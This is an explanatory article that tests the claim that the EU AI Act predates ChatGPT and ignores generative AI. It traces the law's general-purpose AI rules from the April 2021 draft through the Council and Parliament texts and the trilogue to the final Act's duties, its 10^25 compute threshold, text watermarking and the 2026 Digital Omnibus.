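# The claim that the EU AI Act predates ChatGPT and ignores generative AI

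## The claim and the April 2021 draft

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets safety and documentation rules for others, and binds companies outside the EU when people inside it use their systems. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models by their capabilities. A GPAI model is one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. Large language models, which produce text in answer to a written request, are the main example.

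Critics often say that the EU wrote this law before the American company OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, and that the law therefore ignores generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. Dates can settle the first claim, but only the text of the law can settle the second, which doesn't necessarily follow from the first. An old law can cover a new product, just as speed limits apply to cars designed after the limits came in.

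Whether each statement is true also depends on which document the speaker means. Since 2021, people have used the name "AI Act" for a series of texts that differ a good deal, the first of which was only a proposal.

### From proposal to law

Most EU regulations go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The Council, which represents member states' governments, then agrees a negotiating position, called a "general approach" in the case of the AI Act. The European Parliament votes on its own amendments. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council settle on a single text in closed meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. Both institutions must adopt the result, and the EU then publishes it in its Official Journal.

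The Commission's wording does not bind Parliament or the Council, which together can rewrite articles, delete them or add whole chapters. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the proposal, describes the two as acting "on equal footing". Ó Fathaigh (2021) summarised the draft for a European media-law bulletin in *European Commission: Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, and ended by noting that Parliament and the member states would now consider it, and that it would apply across the EU "if adopted".

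The Commission published its proposal, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021, 588 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The legislative record in EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021) dates the final act to 13 June 2024, and it was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, 590 days after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was therefore released one day before the midpoint of the 1,178 days between proposal and publication.

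The statement about dates is therefore true of the April 2021 draft but false of the law. It remains false if the end point is the day of the final act, when ChatGPT had been available for more than eighteen months. The mistake matters because Council and Parliament changed the proposal before it became law and, according to the European Parliament, their changes included a chapter on GPAI models.

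### Sorting AI by its intended purpose

The statement about content fits the April 2021 draft best, so that draft is the fair text to test it against. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk and attached heavier duties to the riskier ones. Commission documents differ on the number of classes. The *Explanatory Memorandum*, which introduces the draft, has three: unacceptable, high, and "low or minimal". The web page that announced the draft, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), has four, because it splits the bottom class into limited and minimal risk. The four-class version became the common one, and it matches the duties in the draft reasonably well.

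| Class | Main uses in the April 2021 draft | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Harmful subliminal manipulation; harmful exploitation of children or people with disabilities; social scoring by public authorities; live remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places, with exceptions | Ban |
| High risk | Safety components of products that need third-party checks, such as lifts and medical devices; listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, and a conformity assessment before sale |
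| Limited risk | Systems that interact with people; emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; deepfakes | Disclosure |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is classed as high-risk. The draft, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), defines this purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market. Its instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation are the evidence of what it intends.

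The Commission took this method from product safety law, and said so in the memorandum. It works well for lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer knows what a lift is for, can test it for that use, and can warn buyers against other uses. Much of the AI on sale in 2021 was similar, because companies trained and sold each system to do one job.

### A hiring tool and a language model

Under the April 2021 draft, a program marketed for ranking job applications is high-risk, because Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended for recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications". The provider must train and test the program on data that represent the people who will be applying, tell employers how accurate it is and for which groups, and design it so that a recruiter can overrule it. The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment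 and enter the program in a public EU database. These duties make sense because the program has a known task to measure and a known group of people whom its errors could harm.

The second company sells a language model that can rank job candidates when given their CVs and a job description. It can also translate contracts, write computer code, summarise medical articles and do many other tasks. The company's documentation describes it as a tool for working with text and does not mention hiring. Under the draft's test, the model has no listed purpose, so it is not high-risk. It falls into the minimal-risk class by default, although nobody has judged its risks to be minimal.

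If the company instead listed everything the model could do, the model would be high-risk for several uses, including hiring, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. The provider would have to show that its training data suited each use, and test the model for each. Neither outcome is sensible. A model without a fixed purpose does not really fit any of the four classes, and its classification depends on how its provider chooses to describe it.

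The draft also included the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covered uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could still predict. Ranking CVs with a general language model is certainly predictable. But the concept applied only when providers assessed the dangers of systems already classified as high-risk, so it could not close this gap by making a system high-risk.

Article 28 dealt with companies further down the supply chain. Anyone who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system would become its provider and take over the provider's duties. An employer who used a general language model for hiring would not be covered by this rule, because the model was not a high-risk system to begin with. But a software firm that built the model into a recruitment product and sold the product under its own name would be an ordinary provider of a high-risk system, with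 all of a provider's duties. The firm would even be responsible for the quality of training data that it had never seen and that the model's developer held.

The draft required little of the developer in that situation. Recital 60 suggested that suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" should cooperate with providers "as appropriate", but recitals only explain a law and create no duties. Annex IV required the firm selling the finished product to document how it had used "pre-trained systems" from third parties. These two phrases are the closest the European Commission came to addressing GPAI models in 2021, and both treat the model as a component of someone else's product.

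The Commission also could not have fixed the problem later on its own authority. Article 7 of the draft let it add entries to the high-risk list, but only for systems intended for use in one of the eight areas already listed, so a model intended for no particular area would not qualify. The Commission had described its definition of AI as "future proof", which was true in the narrow sense that the list of techniques behind the definition could grow. But Parliament and the Council would have had to amend the law to bring in GPAI models as a category.

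### The rules on generated content

The April 2021 draft covered generative AI systems, but it had a gap concerning models. Article 3 defined an AI system as software, built with techniques such as machine learning, that can "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". "Content" includes a chatbot's answer or a synthetic photograph. The bans in Article 5 therefore applied to generative systems as they did to any other, and the high-risk rules applied if the provider sold the system for a listed use.

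Article 52 also set disclosure duties that applied regardless of a system's risk class, two of which are relevant to generative AI. The first paragraph required providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless the context makes it obvious. This duty would have applied to ChatGPT on the day of its release if the draft had been law. It remains in Article 50 of the final Act, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists chatbots, AI agents and avatars as examples of systems it covers.

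The third paragraph dealt with deepfakes. Anyone using AI to generate or alter images, audio or video that resembled real people, objects, places or events, and that a viewer would mistake for authentic, had to disclose that the material was artificial. The draft made exceptions for law enforcement, freedom of expression and freedom of the arts. Angelica Fernandez, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, called the draft a first attempt to regulate deepfakes at EU level and noted that the Commission had classed them as limited-risk. Oddly, this meant that software for making deepfakes carried only a duty to disclose, while the software police use to detect them was on the high-risk list.

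That rule was narrow in other ways. It applied to the user of an AI system and not to its developer, so companies such as OpenAI would have had no obligation to mark their systems' output. The draft's definition of "user" also left out people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, which excluded many of those who make deepfakes. And the rule covered only images, audio and video, so the draft contained no duty to label generated text. Article 52 would not have applied to a company that published machine-written articles without disclosing their origin, or to a student who handed in a machine-written essay.

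In spring 2023, while lawmakers were revising the bill, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Japan Times that the 108-page draft used the word "chatbot" only once and that its references to AI-generated content "largely referred to deepfakes". The count is good evidence that the drafters were worried about impersonation and fake video, but poor evidence of what the draft covered. The first paragraph of Article 52 would have applied to every chatbot on the market, even though it never uses the word.

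The draft does not use the term "general-purpose AI". The words "general purpose" occur once, in recital 17, which discusses public authorities that give citizens a social score "for general purpose". The draft does not define a GPAI model, impose duties on those who develop one, or mention language models. So the second half of the claim is too strong even for the April 2021 draft, which had some rules on content made with generative AI, but it is partly right, because the draft did not regulate the underlying models.

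ChatGPT did not exist in April 2021, but that does not explain the gap, because large language models already did. OpenAI described GPT-3, a large language model and a forerunner of the one behind ChatGPT, in a research paper in May 2020, and began offering selected outside developers access to it the following month. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write passable prose when given a few examples in the request, without being retrained for each task. The problem of a model with no fixed purpose was therefore visible, at least to specialists, for most of a year before the Commission published its proposal.

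## How general-purpose AI entered the bill, 2021 to 2023

Specialists noticed the gap quickly. In August 2021, at least two replies to the Commission's public consultation on the April draft named GPT-3 as an example of what the draft handled badly.

One reply, from researchers in Cambridge and Valencia, was *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). It described a company that fine-tunes a general language model (trains it further for a particular job) and then uses it for legal or medical decisions. The draft left unclear whether the model's developer or this company had to meet the high-risk requirements, and the researchers warned of loopholes. They urged the Commission to settle the matter "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also wanted to drop the condition that limited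 new high-risk entries to the eight areas already listed. Their example of a risk outside those areas was an AI assistant giving people financial, legal or medical advice, which many people now seek from chatbots.

The other reply came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. In the institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August, Brakel (2021) predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3" and asked for a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. The *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2021) gave the example of an AI that the draft would regulate when it assessed students, but not when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials. The criticism was sound, but the proposed assessment was harder to apply, since nobody can list every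 use of a model that handles almost any text.

### Slovenia's exemption and France's reversal

The Council first proposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the bill. Its presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the government holding it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, received written comments from 18 member states. It then circulated the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

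Slovenia rewrote the definition of an AI system so that its possible outputs included "content (generative AI systems)", and a recital gave text, video and images as examples. This changed little legally, because the April 2021 draft already covered "content", but it put the words "generative AI" in the bill a year before ChatGPT.

The same document exempted general-purpose AI systems from the Act's requirements. It described them as performing generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, video generation, question answering and translation, and said they had no intended purpose in the legal sense. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. A company that sold the system under its own name for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would become the provider and take on the duties.

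Little changed for the language model that can rank job candidates, because the duties still fell on the firm selling recruitment software. But the April 2021 draft had produced this result by accident, and Slovenia made it a deliberate rule. Slovenia's text comes closer than any other in the bill's history to ignoring the models behind generative AI, though its drafters clearly knew that such systems existed.

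France took the chair in January 2022 and reversed the rule. Its text of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and put Articles 4a to 4c in its place. These bound the provider of any general-purpose AI system that customers might use as a high-risk system or as part of one. The provider had to meet the high-risk requirements on:

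- risk management and training data;
- technical documentation and instructions for use;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

France left out the requirements on event logs and human oversight, which depend more on how a customer uses the system. The provider also had to check its own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and give companies further down the supply chain the information they needed.

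Article 4b dealt with the intended-purpose problem by changing references to a system's intended purpose in the high-risk rules to mean its "possible use" in a high-risk setting. The developer of the language model could therefore no longer avoid those rules by not mentioning hiring. Article 4a applied the duties even if the developer supplied only a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning to its customers. It also kept the Act's bans and disclosure rules in force for general-purpose systems.

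There were two exemptions. Article 4c exempted a provider that had explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith, and not if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Read strictly, that condition leaves very little of the exemption, because the developer of a capable language model nearly always has such reasons. The other exemption covered micro, small and medium-sized firms, so a small firm with a powerful and popular image generator would have had no duties under Article 4b.

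By then the debate was about existing products. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published the same month, included GPT-3, Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 among its examples. It argued that exempting general-purpose AI would leave European companies, many of them small, responsible for mainly American systems whose risks they could not fully examine. It also noted that parliamentary committees had proposed amendments on the subject, and that the German MEP Axel Voss had suggested a version of the paper's definition. The question was therefore open in both Parliament and the Council six months before ChatGPT's release.

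### The general approach, agreed twelve days before ChatGPT

Industry groups opposed the French approach. On 27 September 2022, BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, published a statement, backed by ten associations, asking the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that covering it would abandon the risk-based method, put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and harm open-source development. The objection about method is serious, because a law that measures risk by use needs some other basis for a rule that applies before anyone has chosen a use. The French text relied on guesses about what customers might do.

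Campaigners answered that responsibility should go to whoever could act on it. Ten civil society organisations wrote in October that only a handful of companies provided such systems, and that those companies had the money, computers and researchers to check them (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). Mozilla (2022), in a brief dated 24 November by its file name, noted that the proposed definitions also covered models already in wide use, such as the object-detection services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell through their clouds. Many of these had no specified intended purpose either. Mozilla warned that the proposals could push the burden of compliance onto smaller firms and relieve some of the world's biggest companies of responsibility. It concluded that the Act could not be "future-proof" unless it dealt with general-purpose AI specifically.

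The member states kept the rules but postponed their effect. Their ambassadors in Brussels unanimously agreed a final text on 18 November 2022, under the Czech presidency. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), document 14954/22, set out that text on 25 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December. The ambassadors had sent the text forward "without any changes", so the adoption date is a poor guide to when governments decided their position.

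The general approach kept Articles 4a to 4c with one large change. France's version had applied named requirements directly. The general approach applied all the high-risk requirements, but only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a detailed rule made under a law and subject to a vote by member states' representatives. The Commission would have had 18 months from the Act's entry into force to write it, after a consultation and an impact assessment. It could adapt each requirement to what was technically feasible, so providers could not have known from the general approach what they would have to do. The Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), presented the implementing act as an alternative to "direct application".

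Before ChatGPT's release, governments had agreed a definition of general-purpose AI that covered it, listing "question answering, translation and others" among such a system's functions. In two smaller changes affecting generative AI, they extended the disclosure rules, including the one on deepfakes, to people acting in a private capacity, and removed police software for detecting deepfakes from the high-risk list.

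### Parliament writes rules for foundation models

Parliament had not yet voted, so only its position could still change in response to ChatGPT. The Council had expected a committee vote in the first quarter of 2023, but it took place in May, after Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, had changed their approach to generative AI.

In February 2023, Parliament's co-rapporteurs proposed adding to the high-risk list systems whose text a reader might mistake for human writing, unless a person reviewed the text and took legal responsibility for it. This would have extended the existing high-risk approach to chatbots, regardless of what the text was for. In March they turned to duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI), and by late April the political groups had agreed on a separate set of rules for "foundation models", Parliament's term for roughly what the final Act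 calls GPAI models. *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, a brief led by researchers at the AI Now Institute, added outside pressure for such rules. It drew more than 50 signatories and called for the rules to cover a spectrum of technologies.

The European Parliament adopted the committees' version as its position on 14 June 2023, without further changes, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes its definition of a foundation model as one that is "trained on broad data at scale", is designed for general output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. The definition does not mention high-risk uses.

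Article 28b set out what the provider of such a model had to do before releasing it, whether on its own, in a product, as an online service or under an open-source licence. The provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remained. It could use only datasets it had examined for suitability and bias. It had to test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and limit the model's energy use. It also had to write documentation that companies using the model could rely on, run a quality management system and enter the model in the EU database.

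Paragraph 4 added three duties for generative AI, which it defined as systems specifically intended to produce content such as complex text, images, audio or video. Providers had to:

- follow the rule on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system;
- train and design the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyright-protected material used in training.

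Parliament's press release, which IO+ reposted as *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, said that systems like ChatGPT "must disclose that content was AI-generated". This was less precise than paragraph 4, which referred to the rule about interacting with a machine and did not create a general duty to label every machine-written text.

Parliament kept the rest of the bill's structure, including its risk classes, when it added Article 28b. The law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) describes the text as taking conceptually the same approach as the Commission's 2021 proposal. A company that built a hiring tool on a foundation model would still have been the provider of a high-risk system, but the model's supplier would now have had legal duties of its own.

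*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls this the first version of the bill to fully account for developments in general-purpose AI. The paper also says that EU legislators were surprised by the popularity of ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The scale of its success probably did surprise them, but the Council had been arguing over such systems for a year and can't have been surprised that they existed.

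### The trilogue

When negotiations began, the Council wanted to impose duties on providers of general-purpose systems that could be put to a high-risk use, and settle the details later. Parliament wanted the law itself to set out duties for developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were used.

In November 2023 the talks nearly failed over foundation models. France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for them and proposed in a joint paper that developers should instead follow codes of conduct, publish a standard description of each model and face no penalties at first. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. All three had joined the unanimous agreement of November 2022, so they had already accepted that general-purpose AI belonged in the law. They objected to binding duties on a model before anyone had turned it into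 a product. Gstrein and colleagues also count Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's position that autumn. On 27 November, DOT Europe and other technology associations also complained of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions".

Spain, which held the presidency, still had to produce a text that both Parliament and the Council could accept. On 28 November it sent ambassadors the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which said the rival approaches seemed to be "motivated by the same concerns and objectives" and combined them. The text took up Parliament's proposal to place duties on models, which it now called "general-purpose AI models". Every provider would have to evaluate its model, document it, inform companies that built on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content,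 and mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines could detect. The text also kept the Council's provision for an implementing act on general-purpose systems that customers could use directly in a high-risk setting.

The compromise also introduced a higher tier for models with "systemic risk". The law would presume that a model had the capabilities for this tier if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A separate presumption, based on reach, applied to models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Providers in the tier would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

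The three governments had wanted codes of practice instead of legal duties. As a concession, the bill let a provider show that it met its legal duties by following a code that the Commission had approved. A provider that chose not to follow one had to satisfy the Commission by other means.

A later draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, whose file name dates it to 6 December 2023, moved several pieces:

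- The computing threshold fell tenfold, to 10^25 operations, and the presumption based on business users disappeared.
- Model evaluation became a duty for the systemic-risk tier alone, which also gained adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and reporting on energy use.
- The duty to mark generated content moved out of the rules on models and into Article 52, with the other disclosure rules.
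- Open-source models without systemic risk escaped most duties, apart from those on copyright and the training summary.

The lower threshold made the rules stricter for the largest models. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the new threshold and well below the old one. However, developers of ordinary models no longer faced the duty to evaluate them that the November text would have imposed.

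The draft seems rushed. One clause refers to a paragraph 1(e) in a list that ends at (d), and another still mentions the deleted test of market reach. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour marathon. The final Act keeps the two tiers and the 10^25 threshold, and drops the implementing act for general-purpose systems.

| Text | Date | Whom it bound on general-purpose AI | What it required |
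|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 draft | 21 April 2021 | No one specifically | Only the general rules on AI systems |
| Slovenian text | 29 November 2021 | Companies giving a system a regulated purpose | The duties attached to that purpose |
| French text | 13 May 2022 | Larger providers of systems with possible high-risk uses | Selected high-risk requirements |
| General approach | 25 November 2022, adopted 6 December | Providers of systems with possible high-risk uses | High-risk requirements, adapted by a later implementing act |
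| *ChatGPT released* | *30 November 2022* | | |
| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 | Providers of foundation models | Article 28b, with extra duties for generative AI |
| Presidency compromise | 28 November 2023 | Providers of GPAI models, and of some GPAI systems | Duties for all models; more above 10^26 operations |
| December draft | 6 December 2023 | Providers of GPAI models | Lighter basic duties; more above 10^25 operations |

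### What ChatGPT changed

The decision to cover general-purpose AI came before ChatGPT. France drafted the provisions in May 2022, and the ambassadors of every member state had accepted them by 18 November. The general approach was weak in that it set no concrete requirements of its own for general-purpose AI. But it did include a legal category, a definition, a named group of companies and a deadline for the details, none of which existed in the April 2021 draft.

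ChatGPT made regulating general-purpose AI urgent. In November 2022 the Council was content to leave the details to a later act, which might have come a year and a half after the law took effect. Seven months later Parliament put the duties in the law itself, and they were among the most contested issues in the trilogue.

The move from systems to models also came after ChatGPT, although the French text had already covered pre-trained models and the Future of Life Institute was using the term "foundation models" in May 2022. The main change was that a provider's obligations, which had depended on a possible high-risk use by somebody else, applied from June 2023 to any provider that made a model available.

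The 2021 and 2022 texts did not divide general-purpose AI into tiers by capability. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave lawmakers a reason to worry about the most capable models, but the opposition of November 2023 probably mattered too, because a higher tier let negotiators keep strict duties for a few large developers and set lighter ones for the rest.

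## What the Act now requires of generative AI

The final Act deals with generative AI mainly in Chapter V, which sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and Article 50, which covers chatbots and generated content. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, so some earlier accounts are out of date.

### Which models count

Article 3's definition of a GPAI model requires "significant generality" and excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

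The recitals show that the lawmakers had large generative models in mind. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, quotes recital 99, which calls these models "a typical example" of a general-purpose AI model because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. Recital 98 gives a rough size of at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Articles 51 and 53, which contain the chapter's central rules, never use the word "generative", so a reader who searches them for it could easily conclude that the law doesn't cover generative AI.

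The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set out a more practical test. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Whether Chapter V applies therefore depends partly on whether a model can generate content. The guidelines give only the Commission's reading of the law, which the EU's courts could reject, but the Commission also enforces the chapter.

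### What every provider owes

The basic duties apply however customers use the model. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models. Annex XI lists what the documentation must cover, including the model's architecture, its training methods, the origin of its data, and the computation and energy used in training.

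The provider must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their own products. The explanation must be good enough for those companies to meet their own duties under the Act, though the provider may protect its trade secrets. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model, using a template from the AI Office.

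Developers of open-source models have lighter duties if they publish the weights (the learned parameters), the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
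| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Article 53 applies to the language model that can rank job candidates, whether or not the developer's documentation mentions hiring. A firm that builds the model into recruitment software is still the provider of a high-risk system, but it can now expect documentation from the developer. The firm still has no right to see the training data, so Chapter V only partly solves the problem of being responsible for data that somebody else holds.

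### The 10^25 threshold

A model belongs to the higher tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure that, so the law uses training computation as a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

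Developers can estimate the figure before they start, using a standard approximation for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and then working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

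Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at roughly 111 billion parameters.

The formula also reproduces an example from the Commission's guidelines, described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula and the guidelines both give 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just short of the 10^23 threshold for counting as a GPAI model. Another example in the guidelines uses hardware time instead, and 370,000 hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips comes to 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

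Computation is a crude measure of what a model can do, so the Act allows exceptions both above and below the threshold. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, such as the model's data, benchmark results and number of users. Negotiators dropped 10,000 business users as an automatic trigger in December 2023, but the figure remains in the annex as a sign of wide reach. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

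Article 55 sets the extra duties for this tier. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

### The Code of Practice

These duties leave many details open, such as how much testing is enough. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to fill them in and submitted it to the Commission on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

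OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code of practice that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, according to the headline of PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta must still show the Commission that it meets its legal duties.

Signing the Code also gives less protection than following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. No such standard appears to exist yet for GPAI models, so the Code is the main guide. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and instead requires it to publish an assessment of the code's adequacy. But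 Article 53 still refers to "an approved code of practice", an inconsistency that may lead to litigation.

### Chatbots, marks and labels

Article 50 keeps the April 2021 draft's rule that people must know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Its main addition, in the second paragraph, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The European Commission says the marks must be "effective, reliable, robust and interoperable", though the Act requires this only as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user put in, are exempt. The marking rule applies directly to developers such as OpenAI, unlike the draft's rule on deepfakes.

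The Act makes deployers, its term for companies or public bodies that use an AI system, responsible for visible labels. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, though the duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

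A company that publishes machine-written news without review must disclose that a machine wrote it. A student who hands in a machine-written essay does not have to, because personal use is exempt, but the essay may carry a hidden mark identifying it as machine-written.

### How companies mark text

An image file is fairly easy to mark because it can hold a signed note about its origin, but plain text has nowhere to put one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains the method the company chose for its Claude models to comply with the Act.

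A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates. Often several would do equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast" after "The weather today was cold and". A random number normally settles the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle it instead. The result looks just as random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a long passage follows the key's pattern more closely than it would by chance.

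Anthropic adapted the technique from Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings, so any loss of quality seems to be small.

The limits are more serious. Detection is unreliable for short passages and for text where only one word is right, such as a sum or much computer code, because both contain too few word choices. A complete rewrite removes the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that human writing might trigger detection after Claude had only proofread it. Anthropic's later explanation suggests this is unlikely for light corrections, which leave few of Claude's own words in the text, but more likely for a translation, where Claude chooses every word.

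Interoperability looks like the weakest point. Anthropic's key can show only that Claude was probably involved, and it can't detect text from another company's model. A teacher or editor who wanted to check a document would have to try each developer's detector. In August, Anthropic was still preparing to offer its own detector.

About 190 organisations, including Anthropic and several other major developers, have signed a separate code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Google's SynthID watermarks text, photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. Anthropic is applying its text watermark worldwide, not only in Europe, because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region".

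### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Sources date the Omnibus differently because it passed in stages. The version in the Official Journal, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists the dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The law bears the date of its signature, 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

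The most important change for generative AI is a pair of new bans. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The other covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Providers may not put a system on the market for either purpose. They also may not put one on the market if its design makes such output a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless they have taken reasonable safety measures, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. Nobody may deploy a system to make such material.

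Foreseeable misuse therefore matters more than it did in the April 2021 draft. It can now be enough on its own to make selling a general image generator without safeguards illegal.

The Omnibus also extended the deadline for adding marks to 2 December for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had to comply from the start. The Omnibus widened the role of the AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying GPAI model. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for both ChatGPT and its underlying model, while a small firm that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model generally answers to a national authority.

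For companies further down the supply chain, the Omnibus added AI models by name to a rule on written agreements. Under this rule, the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system that contains it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This will help the recruitment firm only once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

The Omnibus did not amend the core GPAI rules in Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold and the duties, or in Article 101, which sets the fines. Its long delays applied to high-risk systems, for which standards and national authorities were not ready.

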